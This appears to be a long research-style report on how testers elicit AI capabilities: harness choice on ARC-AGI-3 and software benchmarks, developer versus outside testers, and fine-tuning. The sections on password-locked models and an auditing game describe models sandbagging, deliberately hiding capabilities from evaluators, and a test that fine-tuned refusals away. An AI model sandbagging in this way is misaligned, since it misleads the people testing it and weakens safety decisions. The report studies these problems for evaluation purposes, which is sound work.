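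Models seem to have learned to avoid many of the software repair failures that a harness could fix. On longer and less familiar tasks, strong models get far enough to run into new failures, and the harness becomes useful again.

Even in software repair, the harness can be important when steps are tightly limited. Zhang and colleagues chose three models for their similar strength, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and ran them on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Going from a minimal harness to one with error recovery, self-checking and better memory management raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Switching models within the same harness changed scores by at most 5 points. Because the models were similar, that small effect is unsurprising, and the study can't show whether stronger models need less help. It also allowed only 50 steps per task, a fifth of the limit on the mini-SWE-agent leaderboard,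 so a harness that wasted fewer steps could help more.

A harness that suits one model family may not suit another. The planner-then-executor harness gave Gemini its best score on GAIA's harder questions but gave Haiku its worst. Testers therefore can't safely assume that the best harness for last year's model, or for a competitor's, will be the best for the model they are testing.

Trying several harnesses can solve much of this. *Harness-Bench* used practice tasks to pick a harness for each model, which raised the share of new tasks completed with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using one harness for all models. Starace recommends running at least one alternative harness to see whether a score depends on the harness. Both methods require money and patience more than unusual skill, especially as many of the harnesses are public. The harness therefore still matters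 for stronger models on hard tasks, but large gaps between harnesses are weak evidence that a tester needs rare expertise to close them.

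## Whether developers get more out of their own models than outsiders do

A developer's staff know how they trained a model, and they build a harness to suit it. If that knowledge helps with elicitation, they should get higher scores than outsiders who give the same model the same tasks. Fair comparisons are rare because the two sides usually have different tools, budgets or versions of the model. One of the fairest came in July 2026, when OpenAI disputed the scores its models had received on a set of puzzle games.

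### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Forgetting therefore lowers a model's score, because the model uses extra actions to relearn what it already knew.

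ARC Prize tested every model on ARC-AGI-3 in the same plain harness, without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's staff reviewed Sol's attempts and traced much of its confusion to two features of the harness.

Suppose Sol steps on a blue tile and a door opens. In its private reasoning, it concludes that blue tiles open doors and plans to look for another blue tile. ARC Prize's harness discarded such reasoning after every action. On the next move, Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not its conclusion or plan, so it had to interpret the game from scratch. When the reasoning is kept, Sol can read its earlier conclusion and head for the next blue tile.

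The other problem was that in long games, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol would eventually lose even the record of the door opening. With compaction, Sol would still have a summary, which might include the rule that blue tiles open doors and a list of the ones it has already tried.

OpenAI reran the benchmark's 25 public games with both settings switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

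OpenAI's knowledge of how Sol was trained led fairly directly to this fix. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each reply or tool call, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, as ChatGPT and Codex also do. ARC Prize's harness therefore put Sol in a situation unlike its training. ARC Prize had already studied GPT-5.5's attempts and written about that model's shortcomings. OpenAI's staff saw Sol flounder in similar ways, but they knew what it was missing.

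Both settings were available in OpenAI's public Responses API, where a customer retains Sol's reasoning by passing along the ID of the previous response. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes them as documented features that any developer can use. The staff's advantage was knowing how much these settings mattered. That advantage may recur, since OpenAI says it had previously traced surprisingly low scores to a tester's harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

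OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a higher score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Sol's new 38.3%. But OpenAI measured Sol's score on the public games, while ARC Prize measured Opus's on private ones. In ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 7.8% to Opus's 30.2%. That comparison may be unfair to Sol, because people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

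### ARC Prize's neutral harness

ARC Prize wants to compare models on equal terms and measure what each model works out for itself. A harness written for these games contains some of its author's understanding of them. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but its score on another game stayed at 0%. A high score on familiar games may therefore reflect the harness author's understanding more than the model's ability.

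In his reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder. He thought that running each developer's models with different settings might be unfair, but that it was acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

Chollet also said that ARC Prize had gone back and forth with OpenAI about how best to test its models, especially about compaction. He was glad the company was "starting to figure out the answer". Although ARC Prize could ask the developer directly, the right settings still took time to find. Apparently, OpenAI's own staff didn't know from the start what their model needed on this benchmark. They had to read the failed runs, as any tester would.

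### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September ARC Prize used two harnesses to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games, which it shows to models but doesn't publish. The Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

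| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A tester who kept the Standard harness and only raised the reasoning effort would have scored far below the adapter. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $18,800 compared with about $26,100 for the best Standard run, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved in both setups.

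The first row is hard to explain. If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has little reasoning to retain, and most of the 61.5 points must come from compaction or some other difference in what the model sees. ARC Prize did not report results for each setting separately. Under its testing policy, each score comes from one run, so chance may explain why low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 35 points in every row.

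Astra's results allow two very different estimates of the insider advantage. An outsider who knew only the Standard harness would have missed 37 points. But ARC Prize is also an outsider, and it scored 99.9% once it used the documented settings, so OpenAI's staff could have added at most 0.1 points. The knowledge that made this difference fit in a blog post published about five weeks before the Astra results. Because 99.9% is so close to the maximum, it can't show whether insiders would do better on harder games.

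TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI benefited from the confusion, since it used the 99.9% score to support its claim that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun. ARC Prize declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize has its own interests, since it accepts donations from AI labs, but it says the money doesn't influence testing, and its policy bars staff with a stake in a lab from decisions about that lab's models.

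### What outsiders got from the public games

Some outsiders had already gone further than OpenAI's July result by giving models tools. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, a study from Duke University, built a small addition to Codex and Claude Code. Their harness records every observation, action and outcome in a log file, which the model searches with ordinary commands or its own code. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that replayed all its past actions through a simulation it had built. When the simulation's predictions differed from the recorded boards, the model corrected the rules it had inferred.

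GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4% in ARC Prize's official test, scored 41.2% on the public games with this harness, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for the newer Sol. WorldModeler, another outside harness, had reached 45.1% with GPT-5.5. Fable 5 reached 97.4% when Fox and colleagues took the better of two runs on each game.

These scores show that outsiders with public software could get a great deal out of the models without knowing how the developers trained them. The Duke harness needed a prompt of only about 30 lines, compared with about 600 for WorldModeler. On average, the harness added 18 points to what the same coding agents scored without the log. The developers had built those agents, so some of the credit is theirs. The scores don't show that Duke's researchers are better at elicitation than OpenAI's staff, because Duke's agents could write and run code, while OpenAI had followed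 the benchmark's rule against tools.

Companies that sell or promote agent software have claimed even more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with an official score of 30.16%. The post doesn't name the set of games it used, but it mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. The official score comes from the semi-private games and a harness without tools, so the 70-point difference can't be credited to the harness alone. Strands Agents adapted Duke's method and published its code, so others can check the result, but this is a vendor's report on its own product.

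Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, makes a similar claim for an agent that uses GPT-5.6. The 100% runs were "warm". The best evidence here is a run with GPT-5.6 Sol that Agno, the software company behind the project, labels "cold", apparently because the agent started without lessons from earlier play. That run scored 96.15% on the public games, while OpenAI had reported 38.3% for the same model. Here too, the agent software differed and the company reported its own score.

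These scores may be too high because outsiders can study the public games while they build a harness. Agno says the public games are also easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder. ARC Prize lists outside scores on ARC-AGI-3 as self-reported on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and doesn't normally verify them. The Duke study is the strongest of the three because it compares agents with and without the log under the same conditions.

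### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

ARC-AGI-3 was unfamiliar to both developers and outsiders. A developer's advantage is more likely to show up in software work, because Anthropic and OpenAI have worked for years on Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether models had longer time horizons with these developer-built harnesses than with METR's own general ones.

METR compared Claude Code with the simple ReAct loop using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. Triframe is a harness METR originally developed for o1-preview, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. ReAct and Triframe are general harnesses, and METR hadn't tuned either for a particular family of models.

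METR used bootstrapping to see how far chance could explain the differences, which means it drew many random samples from the results and repeated the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favors Triframe, but METR didn't find either difference statistically significant.

The run records suggest why the native harnesses did no better. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively and step in when something goes wrong, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, although no user was present. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan for one task, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it used up most of its queries in a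 script that didn't print the answers.

The result has several limitations. METR thought its versions of the two native harnesses were still rough and that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might improve them moderately. A GPT-5 model trained specifically for Codex might also have done better in that harness, though METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, but when METR repeated that test with four times the token budget, the preliminary result barely changed. METR also compared each native harness with the general harness that had worked better for that model in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

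METR had seen something similar in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI named after its own harness, Codex. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual harness and less than an hour with Codex, but the two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the usual one, although compaction had been part of OpenAI's solution on ARC-AGI-3. METR notes that it had put much less work into the simple harness.

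These tests suggest that outsiders lose little by using a good general harness instead of the developer's product. They provide less evidence about what the developer's own staff could achieve, because METR tested the software as the companies supplied it, with minor modifications, and so did not measure skill in adapting it. An Anthropic engineer who wanted the highest score on METR's tasks would presumably change Claude Code first, perhaps by removing the instructions that assume a user is present.

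### Native harnesses against four alternatives

*Finding the Right Fit*, from October 2026, tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in their native harnesses and in four others (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen). The tasks came from three benchmarks of computer work, TUA-Bench (120 tasks), ALE-CLI (99) and Terminal-Bench 4 (63). The table converts the scores to a scale of 0 to 100 and adds the average for the four non-native harnesses.

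| Benchmark | Native harness and model | Native score | Best alternative | Average alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| TUA-Bench | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| ALE-CLI | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| ALE-CLI | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 56.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
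| Terminal-Bench 4 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 55.6 | 60.3 | 54.0 |

The native harness came first in two of the six comparisons, both times with Claude. That is slightly better than chance, since with five equally good harnesses the native one would come first about one time in five. The native harness also beat the average alternative in five of the six comparisons. Someone who picks a harness at random would probably do worse than with the developer's own, but someone who tries all five will often find a better one.

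The study also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek's own harness, DeepSeek Harness, though it groups that harness with the third-party ones. With this model, DeepSeek Harness scored lowest of the four alternatives on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4, where it solved 6 of the 63 tasks and the runner-up solved 5.

Small differences like that one may be luck, because the study counted one run per task and didn't measure how much results vary between runs. Claude Code's eight-point deficit on Terminal-Bench 4 amounts to five tasks. The harnesses also differed in tools and limits, so the scores don't show which part of a harness helped.

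The run records give a better idea of the cause. In ten pairs of runs on the same tasks, the researchers examined 192 failures to which the model could have responded, and it responded to 180 of them on its own initiative. The difference usually came from whether the harness gave the model usable information about the failure.

In one task, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. It started an image editor with a script that never told the program to quit, so the program never exited. The PI harness puts no time limit on commands unless the model sets one, and Kimi hadn't, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then found that the script lacked a quit command, checked the image and passed, partly because the program happened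 to have saved the image before it hung.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be why PI's sparse design suited it so well on two of the three benchmarks. Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. OpenHands stopped 48 of Kimi's runs because the model kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Across all models, OpenHands stopped 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero.

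A developer's staff might learn of habits like these first. But an outsider can also find them in the records of a few dozen runs, and adding a time limit to a command is easy. Much of the relevant knowledge is about how a model behaves, which anyone who can run it can observe.

*Finding the Right Fit* cites a result suggesting that training may still give native harnesses some advantage. When researchers trained a Qwen model further inside several harnesses, it gained 0.6 points in Qwen's own harness and 22.6 in Codex. Perhaps it gained so little in Qwen's harness because its developer had already trained it to work there. If so, outsiders get the same advantage when they install the developer's harness.

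### Experience, early access, information and permissions

A developer's team can get a higher score than an outsider for at least four reasons, and they need different remedies.

Experience is the skill people gain by working with many models and reading many failed runs. OpenAI's staff used it when Sol appeared stupid and they looked for the cause in the harness. But METR and university groups do similar work, and their results suggest that people can gain much of this skill without working for a developer. None of these studies compared people directly, for example by giving former developer staff and other testers the same model and budget.

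A developer has more time to work with its model because its staff can try out harnesses on unfinished versions, while an outsider may get the final version shortly before release or only afterwards. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max benefited from some early access, since METR had examined failed runs by an earlier version. The developer's advantage fades once everyone has the model, but that is too late for a safety test that has to inform the decision to release it.

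Developers have private information about training, such as whether a model always had its earlier reasoning in view, and they can write it down. For its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR obtained a statement from OpenAI that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR didn't verify this and says it assumed the statement was true. The statement also doesn't cover techniques with moderate effects or any that OpenAI's staff hadn't discovered. Even so, asking for such a statement is an easy way to reduce the developer's advantage, because the developer has to do little more than answer honestly.

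A developer can run its own model without the usual refusals, read all of the model's private reasoning, fine-tune it freely and use settings that aren't for sale. After Astra's launch, OpenAI raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW, relying on reporting by Fortune, says that the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. Elicitation skill wouldn't give an ordinary customer access to that setting. Outsiders also face smaller restrictions. For example, OpenAI's Responses API didn't let METR request several alternative answers at once, so METR's harness used more tokens for each action.

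Experience is the only insider advantage that a person fully keeps when changing jobs. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a government institute keeps her skill. She also remembers how OpenAI trained the models she worked on, but that information starts to go out of date when OpenAI trains the next model. She loses early access and special permissions unless the institute negotiates its own.

The ARC-AGI-3 episode probably makes private information look easier to obtain than it usually is. OpenAI wanted a high score on a prominent test of intelligence, so it explained publicly how to get one. On a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a high score may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so its staff have less reason to volunteer a setting that would raise the result. Outsiders may therefore need formal assurances most on tests like this, where the developer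 has little to gain from giving them.

### Putting outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The two promises could reduce all four advantages, though by different amounts.

The biggest change from embedding evaluators with developers would probably be earlier access. Evaluators could start work on a model while the developer was still training it, which would give them time to learn its habits before the developer decided whether to release it. They could also question the people who trained it. An embedded tester might have heard on the first day that OpenAI's models are meant to be given their earlier reasoning. Over a year or two, evaluators would gain much of the experience that the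 developer's staff have, so testing organisations would depend less on hiring former employees.

Working in a developer's offices doesn't automatically give outside evaluators the permissions they need. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model. To match the developer's own testers, embedded evaluators would need to be allowed to run the model without refusals, use its highest settings, spend enough on long runs and choose their own questions.

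Working closely with a developer can also limit what testers may publish. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and it says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Evaluators who work alongside the training team would see far more information that the company wants to keep private. If they learn a useful technique under such terms, they can use it in their own tests but may not be free to share it with other outside testers.

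## Fine-tuning as a way to reveal what a model can do

Suppose a tester asks a model to find a way into a computer network and gets a poor answer. The model may be incapable of a better one, its developer may have trained it to avoid such tasks, or it may be hiding what it can do. Better instruction-following doesn't rule out the last two explanations, because in both cases the model has learned not to follow this particular instruction fully. Most of the arguments about prompts and harnesses assume that the model is trying to do the task well.

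Sandbagging is when a model conceals its true capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that developers could cause it by mistake. Trying to delete dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model not to refuse may remove its open refusals but leave it covertly underperforming. Redwood Research adds that a model may have learned to imitate people, and so answers as a person would even when it could do better.

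*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. To test whether a model can translate French words, it's reasonable to ask it to act as a professional translator, but not to paste a French dictionary into the prompt. If a reasonable prompt exists but the tester doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from that tester, though fine-tuning may still bring it out.

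### How testers use fine-tuning to measure a capability

The tester uses some tasks for training and others for the test. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good work. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. If the test score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the skill already. One example of a correctly repaired invoice program can't teach a model to program, but it might be enough to stop the model from handing in bad repairs.

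The tester has to decide how closely the training tasks should resemble the test. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for the test. A model that sandbags on only one of the test tasks could still do so after training. The tester also needs a reward that tracks good work. If human graders can't recognise an excellent answer, training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes.

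The amount of training also matters, because too little can leave the skill hidden and too much may teach the model something it couldn't do before. Taylor and colleagues encountered the second problem with noughts and crosses. Their computer opponent always played the same way, so a model trained on a single winning game could win again by repeating the moves. Most models reached nearly 100%, which is very weak evidence of how well they could play before training. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score on the evaluation, which somewhat inflates the estimate.

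In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work on how fine-tuning affects safety for using limited and seemingly random fine-tuning settings. They want researchers to tie fine-tuning to a specific capability goal.

If fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill, whether that distorts the measurement depends on who will have access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so attackers can train it themselves, and it hardly matters whether the tester revealed a skill or taught it. When customers can't fine-tune a closed model, counting a skill that the tester taught it overstates what they could get it to do.

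### Password-locked models

Testers rarely know what hidden capabilities a model has, so they can't easily tell whether their methods have found them all. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding capabilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the lost performance without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could see how much they had missed.

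On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered hidden performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

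Bad demonstrations were a bigger problem than scarce ones. When trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their performance with the password, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. When the task was to explain errors in code, even good demonstrations didn't fully restore performance, probably because the models couldn't imitate them well.

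Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't need demonstrations. It often worked if the locked model sometimes got the answer right. The weak model was very bad at maths problems, so training had few right answers to reward and the results were worse. Training never restored the abilities of a model locked to produce random text. The researchers also had trouble getting PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work. A team with more experience of PPO might have succeeded, which is weak evidence that human skill matters here.

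These were small models even for 2024, mostly with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had locked them in a fairly simple way. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that had been locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked later. Capabilities that become hidden naturally may be even harder to recover. The study also can't show that fine-tuning is the only way to unlock the models, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make them resist clever prompts.

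### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder test. A red team built five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding some of their ability. The sandbagging models closely imitated a real, weaker model. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make the other three look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers.

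In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged one of five models correctly. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It got two right.

This result is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it sounds, because the blue team's job was harder than elicitation. The team had to distinguish hidden ability from ordinary room for improvement. Training on a single correct demonstration raised the scores of one sandbagger, Cedar, above the level it reached with its password. But it also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points on hard science questions, and the blue team wrongly continued to suspect that model. For a tester who only wants to know the most a model can do, those 10 points are useful information whatever caused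 them.

The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking exercises that required tools. The blue team didn't have time to set up training on tasks with tools, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking and concluded that Oak wasn't sandbagging. After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the larger gain must have come from something other than undoing the red team's work.

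The blue team was therefore allowed to use a method that worked, but it missed Oak because it had not yet tried the right task. More time would have fixed this, and better judgement about what to try first might have too.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help at all, and it made performance on most tasks much worse. Taylor and colleagues note that the same approach had worked in earlier studies of password-locked models, including *The Elicitation Game*, but that earlier work often used training data much closer to the tests. The models also differed, so we can't be sure the data explains the results, but it's plausible that the technique gave opposite results because the teams applied it differently.

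Single demonstrations succeeded, but the blue team took them from a stronger Claude model. Someone testing the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to take them from, and human experts may not be able to demonstrate everything the model being tested can do.

### Bounding people and bounding models

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, the tester estimates how much a person could get out of a model by prompting it, building software around it or training it. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the tester estimates how dangerously the model might behave if something in real use triggers behaviour that never appeared in the test. The auditing game is of the second kind, because the worry is that a model will perform poorly when tested but well afterwards.

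Human-bounding elicitation depends directly on the testers' skill, because they stand in for attackers and have to be at least as good. Redwood Research argues that 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and be more skilled. But the contractors couldn't represent the whole machine learning research community, which may invent much better methods after the test. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to the results. The developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the first test has to allow for methods invented later.

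For the second kind, the tester doesn't have to outdo an attacker. If a model does badly because it reasons that it ought to look safe, "don't sandbag" is a simple lesson that training might teach from very few examples. The single demonstrations that unlocked Cedar and Oak fit this argument. Much depends on whether the model also sandbags on the training tasks and whether training penalizes it for doing so.

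People still have to choose the tasks and supply the examples, and Redwood Research thinks they could fail for mundane reasons. A model's best way of doing a task may be nothing like a human's. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to copy people might have lowered their performance. A model may also distinguish demonstrations from its own writing, imitate them during training, and go back to sandbagging when it generates its own text. Under reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying its best strategies, so that training never rewards them.

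Some of these problems get worse as models improve. Once a model can do things that no person can demonstrate or judge, testers will still need skill to elicit them, but skill may no longer be enough.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. The staff acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They made one version that no longer refused requests, then trained further versions for biology and for hacking.

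The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The gain came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater ability. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

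Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two were about equal on average. The fine-tuned model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in the comparison, but OpenAI hadn't given the others the same training, so their worst-case capabilities may be greater than the comparison shows.

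Training for hacking had very little effect. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing, which had helped in biology, gave the model useful information in only 4% of attempts. The staff also tried using demonstrations from an unreleased predecessor of o3 and letting the model choose among several possible actions. None of these methods added more than four points.

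The model may have been capable of more than this result shows, because many of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. Better harnesses have fixed failures like these in other models, and Wallace and colleagues admit that theirs was basic. They mention that other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. They also had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on. OpenAI's staff were presumably very good at training models but may have been weaker on the harness, so the result puts a fairly strong bound on what training could add and a weaker one on what a better harness could add.

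OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model didn't reach the High threshold in either area, even with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it also published the study's weaknesses.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release. It proposes that developers consider the whole range of altered models that others might make, including those made by combining several models or editing a model's internals. This would take much more work than training two specialised versions.

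### Permission or experience

A developer's staff seem likely to have their biggest lead over outside testers in fine-tuning, because training models is their business, but a large part of that lead may come from being allowed more access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often restrict outside testers to black-box access, which only lets them send the model requests and read its answers. Fine-tuning on the tester's own data requires the next level of access. Choosing the mathematical objective of the training requires the level above that, which Charnock and colleagues say no outside tester has yet tried on a closed model.

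Elicitation skill can look more important when testers aren't allowed to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box results depend on which elicitation techniques the tester uses. In the auditing game, 160 hours of work without training mostly produced wrong answers, and training on one demonstration then unlocked Cedar. An average team that is allowed to fine-tune may get more from a model than an excellent team that can only write prompts.

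Developers are allowed to fine-tune their own models for testing, but they don't always do so. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reviewed the public reports for *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and he found limited evidence that it had done so. One commenter recalled that in 2022 colleagues had expected fine-tuning to become part of such tests. If this work was still rare inside the companies, fewer of their former employees will have practised it, though many will have trained models for other purposes.

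The most helpful evidence would be a comparison of several teams with the same model, the same permission to train it and the same budget. None of the studies here provides one. Taylor and colleagues had a single blue team, and Wallace and colleagues report only OpenAI's own attempt. The blue team's failure to test Oak on the right task and Greenblatt and colleagues' trouble with PPO suggest that results would vary between teams, but they don't show by how much. Open-weight models would make such a comparison easier because everyone already has permission to train them. The teams would still need equal computing power, because few outsiders can spend millions of dollars on one test.

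Permission and experience also become hard to separate over time, because people who can't fine-tune the strongest closed models don't learn how those models respond to fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues say one security risk of wider access is that testers who work with several developers might carry unwritten knowledge from one to another. Developers who worry about this presumably think they have such knowledge.

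Even testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model need time to do it. Charnock and colleagues say that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A week leaves little time to collect demonstrations, train the model, examine its failures and try again.

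## How quickly know-how about one model loses its value

An elicitation technique that works on one model may add nothing on the next, either because the newer model already does what the technique was meant to bring out or because the technique needs to be refitted to the new model. The old technique's score on the new model can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes more than one measurement.

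### Three measurements

Suppose a tester has fitted a long prompt to an older model, and a newer model arrives. Three gains, each measured against a plain prompt on the same model, separate the two kinds of loss:

- original gain = points the prompt adds on the older model
- carried gain = points the unchanged prompt adds on the newer model
- refitted gain = points the prompt adds on the newer model after the tester has adapted it

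The losses follow by subtraction:

- total loss = original gain − carried gain
- mismatch = refitted gain − carried gain
- absorption = original gain − refitted gain

Mismatch and absorption always add up to the total loss. The table works through four invented cases.

| Case | Original gain | Carried gain | Refitted gain | Mismatch | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mismatch | 12 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
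| Mostly absorption | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| The old prompt now does harm | 12 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| The newer model makes better use of it | 12 | 3 | 15 | 12 | −3 |

In the first case, a tester who keeps working with new models scores 7 points more than one who reuses the old prompt. In the second, the same effort adds 1 point. Keeping up is worthwhile only when there is a mismatch, and even then it can be easy. In the third case, the best adaptation is to delete the prompt, which anyone can discover by trying a run without it.

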